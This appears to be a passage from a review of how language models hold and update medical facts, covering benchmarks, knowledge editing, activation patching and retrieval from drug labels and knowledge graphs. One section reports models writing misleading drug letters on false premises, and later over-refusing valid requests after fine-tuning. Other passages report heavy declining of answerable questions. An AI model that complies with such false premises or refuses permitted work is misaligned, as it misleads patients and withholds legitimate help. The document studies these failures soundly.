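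|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 |
| Change | +6.8 | +4.1 | |

Without retrieved passages, medical training added 6.8 points. MedGemma was right and Gemma 3 wrong on 231 questions, and the reverse was true on 144. This gives a χ² of 86²/375, or 19.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. After correction for guessing among four options, the scores without passages are about 29% for Gemma 3 and 38% for MedGemma. Adding passages did not change either model's score by a statistically significant amount.

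This is good evidence that medical training can still help a small general model on exams, but weaker evidence that it helps with looking up medical facts. Most MedQA questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, which takes reasoning as well as memory. The questions are also public, so either model may have seen them. Buskila saw no reason to think this favoured one model over the other, but a model with extra medical training has had more chances to see exam material.

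Other results on MedGemma vary with the task. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues found that it often came second on written answers about HIV, while the other specialist models they tested did no better than general ones. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), where models answered questions about full research articles, MedGemma did about as well as Gemma 3. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the 4B version did worse than its base model on tasks built from real clinical records, although it had improved on exams.

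### Larger models and newer specialist ones

Some recent specialist models do better than those of 2023 and 2024. In *Tug of Watts*, further medical training raised Qwen3-14B's average on medical question sets from 74.7% to 81.0%, and the larger Qwen3 models gained the most. *Medmarks* (2026) compared newer specialist models with their base models and found gains on most of its datasets. These results suggest that medical training does not generally make models worse. But most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, and few of the matched comparisons tested the kind of fact stored in PrimeKG or UMLS.

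People can choose models outside matched pairs, and size often matters more than medical training. *LiveMedBench* (2026) ranked 38 models on medical cases, and the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every specialist model. MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. Medical training can therefore still be useful to a hospital that must run a small model on its own computers.

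Specialist products differ from specialist models because a product can add search and sources to whatever model it uses. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated a specialist clinical tool more accurate, more complete and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Another recent evaluation had found general tools ahead of the same product on several clinical measures. Neither result shows which system holds more medical facts in its parameters, since the physicians judged finished answers.

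## Checking that answers are consistent, admit ignorance and can be updated

A tester has to check separately whether a model's answers are consistent, whether it admits ignorance and whether it can be corrected when the facts change, because accuracy on a fixed set of questions does not measure any of these.

### The same disease under another name

Sung and colleagues tested whether a model's answers stay consistent when the subject of a question is called by a different name. They made ten copies of BioLAMA and, in each, replaced the subject of every question with a randomly chosen synonym. For example, "The treatment for arthritis is" might become "The treatment for joint inflammation is". They calculated Acc@5 on each copy and called the standard deviation of the ten scores synonym variance. A low value means that renaming the subjects barely changed the score.

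BERT had the lowest synonym variance, and all three language models varied less than BEST, the PubMed search tool. But BERT also had the strongest prompt bias, and a program that listed the same five symptoms for every disease would have a synonym variance of zero. BERT's scores were also so low that they could vary only a little. Sung and colleagues concluded that BERT was highly biased and unaware of synonyms.

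Another weakness of synonym variance is that it compares only total scores. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right with one set of names and a different 20 right with another set. It scores 20% both times, so its variance is zero, yet many users would get a different answer after changing the name. A stricter test would count, for each disease, how many of the model's first five answers appear under both names. It would also need a baseline from unrelated diseases. Bio-LM's lists for a bone cancer and for a benign growth in a blood vessel share three of their five symptoms, so three shared answers between two names for one disease would not be evidence that the model had recognised the synonym.

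### Brand and generic drug names

Drug names suit this kind of test because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same substance. Gallifant and colleagues introduced the RABBITS dataset of 550 common drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name, in their 2024 paper *Language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks*. They found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and three other models could match the two names almost perfectly. A model can therefore match a drug's names and still be sensitive to which one appears in an exam question.

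The name a model uses in its own answers can depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, counted how often answers that mentioned a drug included its brand name:

| Drug | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Patient asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
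| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

The comparison covers only three drugs, but it matters for grading. Of the 406 answers that recommended lisdexamfetamine to a patient, 134 used only the brand name Vyvanse. A grading program that accepted only generic names would have missed those 134, and the model would have seemed to know less when a patient asked than when a clinician did.

### False claims about drugs the models know

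A user who does not know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such requests, using 50 drugs from RABBITS that ranged from very common to fairly rare in training text. Each model was asked to write a persuasive letter telling people that one version of a drug had new side effects and to take the other version instead. The models had already shown that they could match brand and generic names, so they had the knowledge to spot the flaw.

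Chen and colleagues then repeated the request with two hints. They told the model that it could refuse, and that it should recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

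The smaller Llama 3 8B complied with 47 of the 50 plain requests. When given both hints, it refused 33 without explaining what was wrong with them, so the user would still not have learned that the two drugs were the same.

The hints show that the knowledge was available, but a user who knew to add them would have little need for the answer. Further training on 300 examples of good refusals increased refusals without hints. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. However, of 20 reasonable requests, such as announcing a real drug recall, the retrained GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B only 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a good balance, but a knowledge base that rejected a quarter or more of its valid queries would frustrate its users.

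All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may resist better. The test also asks models to write a letter rather than look up a fact, so it measures obedience as much as reliability. It still reveals a risk that a closed-book score doesn't measure, which is that a model, unlike a database, can adopt the assumption behind a user's question.

### Species that do not exist

To test whether a model admits ignorance, a tester can ask about something invented. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 names for bacteria, 50 of each of four kinds:

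- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field"
- invented Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*
- a real genus with an invented species, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as *Temporibacter coli*

One study asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of individual bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, and to reply "NA" if a name did not belong to a recognised bacterium.

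Of the 11,399 replies, 66% were a correct "NA", and in 33.6% the model claimed at least limited knowledge of a non-existent species. The rate of these false ratings ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names and Grok 4 rejected 96.0%. The average of about a third depends on the mix of models tested, which were released between 2023 and 2025, and is a poor guide to any one of them. The models only rated their knowledge, so the test did not measure how often they would invent properties for these bacteria.

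The wording of the prompt affected how often weaker models gave false ratings. With a short prompt, Llama 3 8B gave false ratings for 98% of the names. A longer prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" lowered the rate only to 97.5%. The rate fell to 74% when the prompt defined each level in concrete terms, such as fewer than ten scientific articles for "limited". Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave few false ratings with any of the three prompts.

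A model that replied "NA" to everything would score perfectly on invented names, so the test also needs real ones. Münch and colleagues had 22 models rate 3,884 real species, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano replied "NA" for about twice as many of them as the other models did. These two models' success with invented names may therefore come partly from general caution. All 22 models agreed on the rating for only 91 species. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 species, while GPT-4o mini did so for 1,391. GPT-4's ratings also matched the number of web pages about each species more closely (a rank correlation of 0.70 against 0.36).

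The ratings were still useful. When the models later assigned traits to real species, such as spore formation, their answers were more accurate where they had rated their confidence higher. A curator could use such ratings to decide which answers to check first.

A database returns nothing for *Temporibacter coli* because it finds no match in its index. A generative model has no index and can continue the text after any name, whether or not that name occurred in its training text. It will reliably reply "NA" only if training has made that reply more likely than any other after unfamiliar names. Familiar parts of a name can lead the model to answer instead. Names can also mislead models about real drugs. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs to identify their ingredients. Training a model to decline can also make it decline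 too often. In *LABEL*, Granite 3.1 declined two in three questions about contraindications.

### How fast the reference facts change

In *PrimeKG-CL*, Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the original PrimeKG graph of June 2021 with a version they rebuilt from July 2023 data. The rebuilt version dropped 889,012 of the original 8.1 million links and added 5.83 million. If a model had memorised the 2021 graph perfectly, about one in nine of its facts would be missing from the 2023 graph, and it would lack 45% of that graph's links.

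These figures are of little use for judging how facts about drugs change, because Radwan and colleagues did not refresh the data from DrugBank, DrugCentral and SIDER, a database of side effects. Most of the growth came from other sources, and annotations of gene functions were the largest part. A link can also disappear because curators reorganised a list of diseases, even if nobody has shown the link to be false.

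The organisation Cochrane reviews all the studies on a medical question, such as whether a treatment works, and updates its reviews as new studies appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, or one in three. For example, the evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children was insufficient in 2011, but by 2019 it supported a small benefit.

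### Outdated answers

Vladika and colleagues put these 512 questions to eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the specialist model BioMistral-7B. Each model had to say whether the evidence supported the treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the superseded verdict 32% to 41% of the time, and the researchers concluded that all eight relied on outdated knowledge.

The results do not support so strong a conclusion. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would give the old one a third of the time. The models also matched the old verdicts about as well as the new ones. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 34.1 against the old verdicts and 31.1 against the new, while Llama 3.3 70B had 26.7 and 34.1. These scores are more consistent with models not knowing the verdicts than with models remembering old ones.

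Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test that separates the two. They found 721 differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines and turned each into a question with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know". This table leaves out a small share of invalid replies:

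| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong options | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 27B (specialist) | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 picked the outdated option five times as often as the other two wrong options combined. Blind guessing would pick it only half as often as those two combined. This is good evidence that most of the model's errors came from advice that was once correct, although an outdated recommendation may also look more plausible than an invented one.

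Accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training text ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer people have cited them yet. Vladika and colleagues found support for this in OLMo 2's public training text, where the titles of newer Cochrane reviews appeared less often. A model can therefore be out of date on facts published well before its training ended.

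Models were 25% to 54% as accurate on questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended as on questions about current guidelines. Guan and colleagues also asked models whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of a given year, and repeated the question for every year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would change in the year the guideline was revised. GPT-5's answers changed in that year for 3.6% of the revisions and fluctuated irregularly for 78.2%.

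That test is very strict because it required 54 correct answers for each revision, 27 about the old recommendation and 27 about the new. If each answer were independently right 98% of the time, all 54 would be right for only about a third of revisions. The percentages are multiples of 1/55, so GPT-5's 3.6% probably means 2 of 55 revisions. The result shows that GPT-5's answers were unstable from year to year, but it exaggerates how often a single answer was wrong.

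*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how outdated rules for staging a tumour can lead to the wrong treatment plan. A model may also justify an old recommendation with evidence that was valid at the time, which makes the error harder to notice.

Putting the new guideline in the prompt helps, but models can still miss part of the change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reflected the change in 98.0% of its replies but included all of it in 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%. Typical errors were leaving out a condition on who should get the treatment or misstating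 how strong the recommendation was.

Two clinicians judged 300 replies and found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong, though an incomplete reply can still be safe. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new guideline cut the share of replies that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that reflected the whole change.

### Editing a fact inside a model

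Knowledge editing tries to change one fact in a trained model without training it again from the start. Some methods rewrite selected parameters. ROME (rank-one model editing) is one of the easiest to follow. It treats a matrix *W* in one of the model's layers as a store that turns a vector *k*, which represents the subject, into a vector that carries what the model associates with that subject. If *v** is the vector for the new fact, ROME replaces *W* with

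*W*′ = *W* + (*v** − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ, where *u*ᵀ*k* = 1

so that *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v** − *Wk*) = *v**. The subject now leads to the new fact.

Every other subject passes through the same matrix, so the output for a subject with vector *k*₂ shifts by (*v** − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k*₂. If *u*ᵀ*k*₂ is close to 1, the edit also gives the second subject the new fact, which is right for another name of the same drug but wrong for a related drug. If it is close to 0, the second subject does not change, which is wrong for a synonym. Database curators avoid this problem because they store facts under identifiers instead of names.

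An edit therefore has to pass several checks. The model must give the new answer, apply it to related questions and keep its other knowledge. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested six methods this way on medical exam questions that each model had answered wrongly. They made one edit at a time. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from MedMCQA:

| Method | New fact correct | Correct in a new clinical scenario | Earlier correct answers kept |
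|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| GRACE (stores edits beside the model) | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

None of the methods taught the model even half of the new facts, although earlier studies had reported success rates over 90% on general facts. Even these results may overstate how well the methods work. MedMCQA questions have four options, and Chen, Luo and colleagues chose only those that the model got wrong, so an edit that merely disturbed the old answer could still produce the right one by luck a quarter of the time or more. MEMIT's 28.3% is hard to distinguish from that. The results improved by up to 11.3% when the researchers taught the model an explanation along with the answer.

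Exam questions are not news, so Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, used real findings from cancer trials. One example is that the drug combination FULV is inferior to another, IFL, for colon cancer. They applied 283 findings from 2025 onwards in weekly batches to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, using 12 methods. These are the changes in accuracy or score, in percentage points, for MEMOIR, the best of the editing methods, and for further training on the new facts:

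| Question about the new finding | MEMOIR | Further training (average of three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | +60 | +49 |
| Reworded | +51 | +36 |
| The two treatments in reverse order | +14 | +19 |
| Open-ended comparison | −1 | about 0 |
| Treatment recommendation | −2 | about 0 |

Given that FULV is inferior to IFL, a database can derive with one rule that IFL is superior to FULV, but the models lost most of their gain when the question named the treatments in the other order. None of the gain carried over to questions about recommendations, which are what a doctor would ask for. The questions were not too hard, because the models improved by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question when the prompt contained the right evidence.

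Later updates also damaged earlier ones. MEMOIR's 48-point gain right after an update shrank by 32 points as more batches followed, and further training lowered scores on earlier findings by 20 to 30 points. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which rewrite parameters directly, harmed unrelated cancer facts and the models' general abilities. This damage is a serious obstacle in medicine, where facts change often. *MedREK* (2025) notes that most medical editing methods handle one edit at a time, although updating many facts at once is more realistic.

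### Where drug and disease facts sit in a model

Editing would be easier if researchers knew which part of a model stores a fact. Activation patching is one way to look for that part. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, for every word piece. Researchers copy some activations from one run into another and measure how much the answer changes.

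Khwaja and colleagues used it to study drug classes in Llama 3.1 8B and OpenBioLLM-8B:

1. They ran the model on a question such as which compound is a vasoconstrictor, ergotamine or araldite, and saved the activations. The answer is ergotamine.
2. They changed "vasoconstrictor" to "bronchoconstrictor", which makes araldite the right answer in their test, and ran the model again.
3. They ran the changed question once more, but replaced the activations at one place in the model with those from the first run.

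They measured the effect as

effect = (*d*_patched − *d*_changed) / (*d*_original − *d*_changed)

where *d* is the gap between the model's scores for ergotamine and araldite in each run. An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means that it did nothing. For example, if the gap is +4 in the original run, −4 after the change and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

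Patching the words for the drug class had a strong effect in the first ten of the 32 layers. The effect was largest in the middle of the class name, whereas earlier work on general facts had found the largest effect at the last piece of the subject. When Khwaja and colleagues patched only the blocks where earlier work had located factual knowledge, patching a single layer made almost no difference, so they had to patch ten layers at a time. The average effect for the class name then peaked at 0.76. Because ten layers are nearly a third of the model, this result locates the fact only very coarsely.

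The results from the early layers also have a simpler explanation. The two questions differ only in the name of the drug class. Replacing the activations for that name near the start of the model is almost the same as putting the original word back, so it would restore the answer no matter where the model stores its knowledge of ergotamine.

The second experiment has a similar problem. Khwaja and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell opposite drug classes apart from the model's activations. It was almost perfect when it used the activations summed over all the tokens in the class name, even before the first layer. But the two names consist of different tokens, so a classifier could separate them without any pharmacological knowledge.

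*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) combined patching with three other methods, including one that removes a layer to see how much the answers deteriorate. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the researchers mapped symptoms to layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, diseases to layers 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37, and drugs to layers 15 to 45. The ranges overlap, and the drug range covers more than a third of the model. They suggest that their maps could show where to apply further training, but they tested no edits.

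Meng and colleagues removed the top layers of the older masked models and repeated their MedLAMA test. Accuracy stayed high without the last of the 12 layers but fell sharply without the last three. The pattern varied by relation, and PubMedBERT did best on "associated morphology of" with only its first three layers. One example of this relation links "posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula" to "traumatic arteriovenous fistula", so the early layers may do well by matching similar names, which takes no knowledge of the disease.

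### Whether a fact in a model can be corrected like a database entry

None of these studies shows that it can. At best, the location studies trace a kind of fact to a broad band of layers, and none tested whether edits work better there than elsewhere. Chen, Luo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trial and error. Their results and those of Thede and colleagues also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Edits might work better in larger models, but users cannot edit models such as GPT-5, whose parameters OpenAI does not release.

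In *MedKIT*, GRACE was the method that behaved most like a database. It stores each edit beside the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It kept earlier updates and did little harm to other facts. But it gained 46 points on the original question and only half a point when Thede and colleagues reworded it, so a doctor who phrased the question differently would probably still get the old answer.

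## Choosing between the model's memory, retrieval and a database

Correcting a fact inside a language model is still harder than correcting a row in a database, so users have to decide for each question whether to rely on the model's memory, add retrieved text to the prompt (which makes the question open-book) or query a curated database without the model. The best choice depends mainly on which relation the question asks about.

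### Literature search against memory

In 2021 Sung and colleagues tested BEST, the PubMed search tool, on the same BioLAMA questions as their models. For each question, they searched for the subject together with a simplified form of the relation's name, as in "(meclozine) AND (medical condition treat)", and treated the names BEST returned as its answers. The table compares BEST's Acc@5 with that of Bio-LM using tuned prompts (OptiPrompt).

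| Given | Find | Source | BEST | Bio-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disease | a drug that may treat it | UMLS | 42.24 | 22.76 |
| disease | a drug used to treat it | Wikidata | 47.24 | 39.57 |
| drug | a disease it may treat | UMLS | 26.22 | 20.39 |
| drug | a condition it treats | Wikidata | 7.34 | 24.94 |
| disease | a symptom | Wikidata | 5.80 | 33.43 |
| gene | a disease associated with it | UMLS | 7.34 | 8.39 |
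| disease | the gene mapped to it | UMLS | 0.00 | 30.27 |

BEST was better than Bio-LM at finding drugs for a disease, but far worse at finding symptoms. The most likely reason is that BEST looks for drugs, genes and diseases, and abstracts about a disease often mention the drugs that treat it. Symptoms such as fever and cough don't fit these categories, so BEST could rarely get one right, however many papers described it. It also scored zero on relations whose answers are mechanisms of action or drug classes.

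The search words probably affected the scores too. BEST scored 26.22 on the UMLS relation from drug to disease, "may be treated by", but 7.34 on the similar Wikidata relation, where the search included the words "medical condition treat". Few abstracts contain those words together. The two sets of questions also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Bio-LM's lead is less impressive than it looks because its symptom lists were very similar for different diseases. Tuning had also probably taught it to write "WT1 gene" as UMLS does, so a search tool that returned "WT1" could have been marked wrong. When the question gave a gene and asked for an associated disease, the two systems scored nearly the same. The comparison is good evidence for searching the literature to find which drug treats a disease, but weak evidence for trusting a model's memory about symptoms.

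### When the passage contains the answer

The open-book half of *LABEL* tests how current small models use text about a drug. Rayeed and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B the 856 harder questions twice, once without a passage and once with one from Wikipedia and PubMed. They grouped the questions by whether the passage mentioned the disease, only its broader family or neither. The table shows the three models' average accuracy.

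| The passage contains | Indications, from memory | Indications, with passage | Contraindications, from memory | Contraindications, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the disease | 76.9% | 88.0% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| only its family | 50.7% | 42.4% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| neither | 43.1% | 31.8% | 17.5% | 8.7% |

A passage that contained the disease added 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications, a difference well within the margin of error. These gains support Rayeed and colleagues' conclusion that models can use a written safety fact as well as a written benefit, but the final scores do not. Even with such a passage, the models got fewer than half of the contraindications right and declined to answer about 42% of these questions, perhaps because the text usually warns of a risk without forbidding the drug.

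Passages without the fact lowered accuracy by 26.0 points on indications and 32.9 on contraindications because the models declined more often. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of the contraindication questions when the passage lacked the fact. Declining is right for a system that should answer only from its sources, but it loses answers that the model would have got right from memory. When the passage gave only the disease family, the models declined less often and frequently chose a related disease instead.

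These results measure reading but not retrieval. Each passage contained the first 800 characters about the drug and a window around every mention of the right answer or its family, up to 1,800 characters. A real search program does not have the answer in advance and will sometimes miss the relevant sentence. When Buskila's program chose passages without that help, neither Gemma 3 nor MedGemma improved significantly on exam questions.

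### Sending safety questions to the drug label

Unlike Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts, FDA labels mention contraindications about as often as indications. Rayeed and colleagues therefore tested a rule they call routing, which supplies a passage of ordinary prose for questions about indications and a passage from the label for questions about contraindications. They used the 726 questions whose drug had a label.

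For 135 of the 346 contraindication questions, the label contained the condition, and accuracy rose from 40.0% with prose to 55.8% with the label. For the other 211, it fell from 17.1% to 12.2%. The overall gain therefore depends on the share *p* of questions that the label covers:

gain = 15.8 × *p* − 4.9 × (1 − *p*)

In this test *p* was 39%, which gives a gain of 3.2 points. The gain falls to zero when *p* is 4.9/(15.8 + 4.9), or about 24%. In the sample that Rayeed and colleagues drew to measure coverage, the labels contained 22.9% of PrimeKG's contraindications. If the models did as well on that sample as on the test questions, sending every contraindication question to the label would gain nothing.

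The program therefore has to check that the label covers the condition before the model answers. Rayeed and colleagues made this check using the recorded answer, which a real user does not have. A user can instead take candidate conditions from a database and search the label for each one.

Over all 726 questions, routing scarcely changed the number of correct answers, but the passages nearly halved the number of wrong ones:

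| Source | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 43.1% | 30.8% | 26.1% |
| Prose for every question | 42.2% | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Label for every question | 40.3% | 14.1% | 45.5% |
| Routed | 43.8% | 16.8% | 39.5% |

When the models gave an answer, they were right 58% of the time from memory and 72% with routing. The gain in correct answers over prose was 1.5 points (interval −0.2 to 3.2), so it could be due to chance.

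A program that searches labels should cover the whole document, because the "Contraindications" section contains only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications, against 22.9% for the whole label. To check whether the matching program had missed facts that were worded differently, four annotators read the section for 50 of the facts it had not found. A majority agreed on 49 of them, and 45 were absent from the section. Most label sentences that mention the contraindicated conditions are in the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions section, or the lists of adverse reactions.

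Matching a name in a drug label is also not enough to confirm a contraindication. PrimeKG lists Crohn disease as a contraindication for the acne drug tretinoin, and a search for tretinoin returned the label of a gel that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin. The bowel disease warning on that label is there because of the clindamycin. For the hormone drug histrelin, the program matched "hypertension" (high blood pressure) to "idiopathic intracranial hypertension", which is raised pressure in the skull.

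Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts and the labels together contain 26.7% of the sampled contraindications. Some of the others count as missing only because PrimeKG records a narrow subtype of a disease while the text names the whole disease. Even so, a program that searches only text, however accurately, cannot replace the database for these facts.

### Querying many databases at once

Instead of searching text, a program can look up triples and give them to the model. Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, did this with BioThings Explorer, a service that sends one query to 61 biomedical sources and combines the results. "Federated" means that the sources stay separate and each keeps its own records. Their system, BTE-RAG, works in four steps:

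1. It identifies the drugs, diseases or processes in the question.
2. It asks BioThings Explorer for the genes, chemicals or drugs linked to them.
3. It turns each triple into a sentence of the form "drug X inhibits gene Y".
4. It puts the sentences into the prompt with the question.

Joy and Su tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For questions about genes, the answer had to match a recorded gene. Names of chemicals and drugs vary more, so for those they counted an answer as a close match if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the recorded answer's vector.

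| Find | GPT-4o mini, alone | GPT-4o mini, with triples | GPT-4o, alone | GPT-4o, with triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a gene related to a disease | 33% | 77% | 56% | 80% |
| the gene through which a drug acts on a disease | 51.0% | 75.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| the chemical in the body that a drug affects | 13.9% | 25.4% | 14.9% | 26.4% |
| a drug that treats a disease through a given process | 13.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 17.1% |

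The triples helped most with genes, and they helped the smaller model more. On the 798 questions about the gene through which a drug acts, they corrected 119 of GPT-4o's answers but made 49 correct ones wrong. Joy and Su found that most of GPT-4o mini's losses across their benchmarks came from a relevant entity buried among many vaguer ones, or from a link missing from the databases.

Discarding less relevant sentences is a partial remedy. On questions about chemicals, most of the gain remained when the program dropped 90% of the sentences, but on questions about processes, the small gain began to shrink after the program dropped 10% to 20%.

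The scores in the last row of the table are too low for both conditions, because several drugs may treat a disease through the same process and the test marked all but one as wrong. Other parts of the test's design favour the system. The benchmark had already linked the names in each question to database identifiers, although GPT-3.5 found every required name in 89% to 99% of questions in a separate check. Three of the four question sets also come from the mechanism database DrugMechDB, and some of the 61 sources may hold the same facts.

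Giving a model access to databases does not always make it more accurate. Joy and Su also tested GeneGPT, which gives the model instructions and worked examples so that it can query a US government gene service itself. On the same 798 questions, GPT-4o scored 42.7% and 44.0% with two versions of GeneGPT, compared with 69.8% from memory.

### Joining a model to a knowledge graph

*Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026) presents DrugKLM, which looks for new uses for existing drugs by combining a language model's suggestions with those of two models trained on the PrimeKG graph. The graph models turn drugs and diseases into vectors and rank drugs by how well they fit the indication relation. One of them gives more weight to triples that many papers support.

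Wei and colleagues measured how many known treatments the system could find, using a physician-compiled catalogue of 1,145 treatments for 91 diseases.

| Source of the suggestions | Recall of known treatments |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 14.15% |
| GPT-4, two-step prompts | 60.26% |
| Two graph models | 67.86% |
| All of DrugKLM | 81.05% |

Wei and colleagues also report a recall of 78.47% for DrugKLM, but that figure covers only the 13 diseases on which they compared it with TxGNN, an earlier graph model that reached 61.24%. The 14.15% covers all 91 diseases, so it should be compared with the 81.05%.

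Recall also grows with the length of the list, so the rise from 14% to 81% does not mean the answers became that much more accurate. In the two-step version, GPT-4 first breaks the disease down into mechanisms and then lists up to 50 drugs for each one. Each graph model adds 100 drugs. The catalogue has about 13 treatments per disease, so even if a list of 200 drugs included them all, 94% of the entries would be other drugs. DrugKLM then scores the candidates, but the recall test measures only whether a known treatment is on the list.

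PrimeKG records indications, and Wei and colleagues do not mention removing the tested ones before they trained the graph models. This is harmless for someone looking up known treatments, since the graph is working as a database, but it makes the 67.86% weak evidence that the graph models can predict unrecorded treatments. The more useful result is that GPT-4's suggestions added 13 points to what the graph models found, so the two sources partly cover different drugs.

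*Better Reasoning, Not Just Bigger Models* (Aghaei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem more clearly. It tests a system that diagnoses diseases by asking about further symptoms. Starting from two symptoms, the system had the right disease among its first three answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the best rival that used a graph. Both the test and the system's reference graph come from PrimeKG, so the result does not show how the system would handle patients whose symptoms differ from PrimeKG's records.

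### Models as builders and checkers of databases

A model can also reduce the work of building a database, which users then query instead of the model. Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025) built *MEDAKA* this way from about 13,000 drug leaflets published by Ireland's medicines regulator. Llama 3.3 70B extracted triples from each leaflet in one pass, covering nine relations that include contraindications, side effects and the tablet's colour.

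The model read every leaflet five times, and Sengupta and colleagues kept only the triples that appeared in at least three of the five outputs. If the runs are independent and a triple appears in each with probability *p*, the chance that it survives the vote is

P = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

A true fact that appears in 80% of runs passes the vote 94% of the time, and a false one that appears in 20% passes 6% of the time. The vote does not remove mistakes that the model makes consistently. One triple in the finished graph lists iron as an ingredient of the painkiller OxyNorm, but the leaflet lists iron oxide.

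The finished graph has 466,359 triples. Of 3,549 triples checked from 100 leaflets, 96.6% were correct, 2.5% were partly correct and 0.9% were wrong. At that rate, the whole graph would contain about 4,200 wrong triples. A check for omissions covered only ten of the leaflets and found that the graph had 87.2% of their facts. These figures combine easy relations, such as colour, with contraindications, where an omission matters most.

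In *MEDAKA*, Sengupta and colleagues standardised names only by putting them in lower case, so two names for one disease can remain separate entries. They also list PrimeKG as having no contraindications in their comparison with other databases, although Rayeed and colleagues counted 30,675. Still, every triple in *MEDAKA* comes from a leaflet that a curator can open, unlike an answer from a model's memory.

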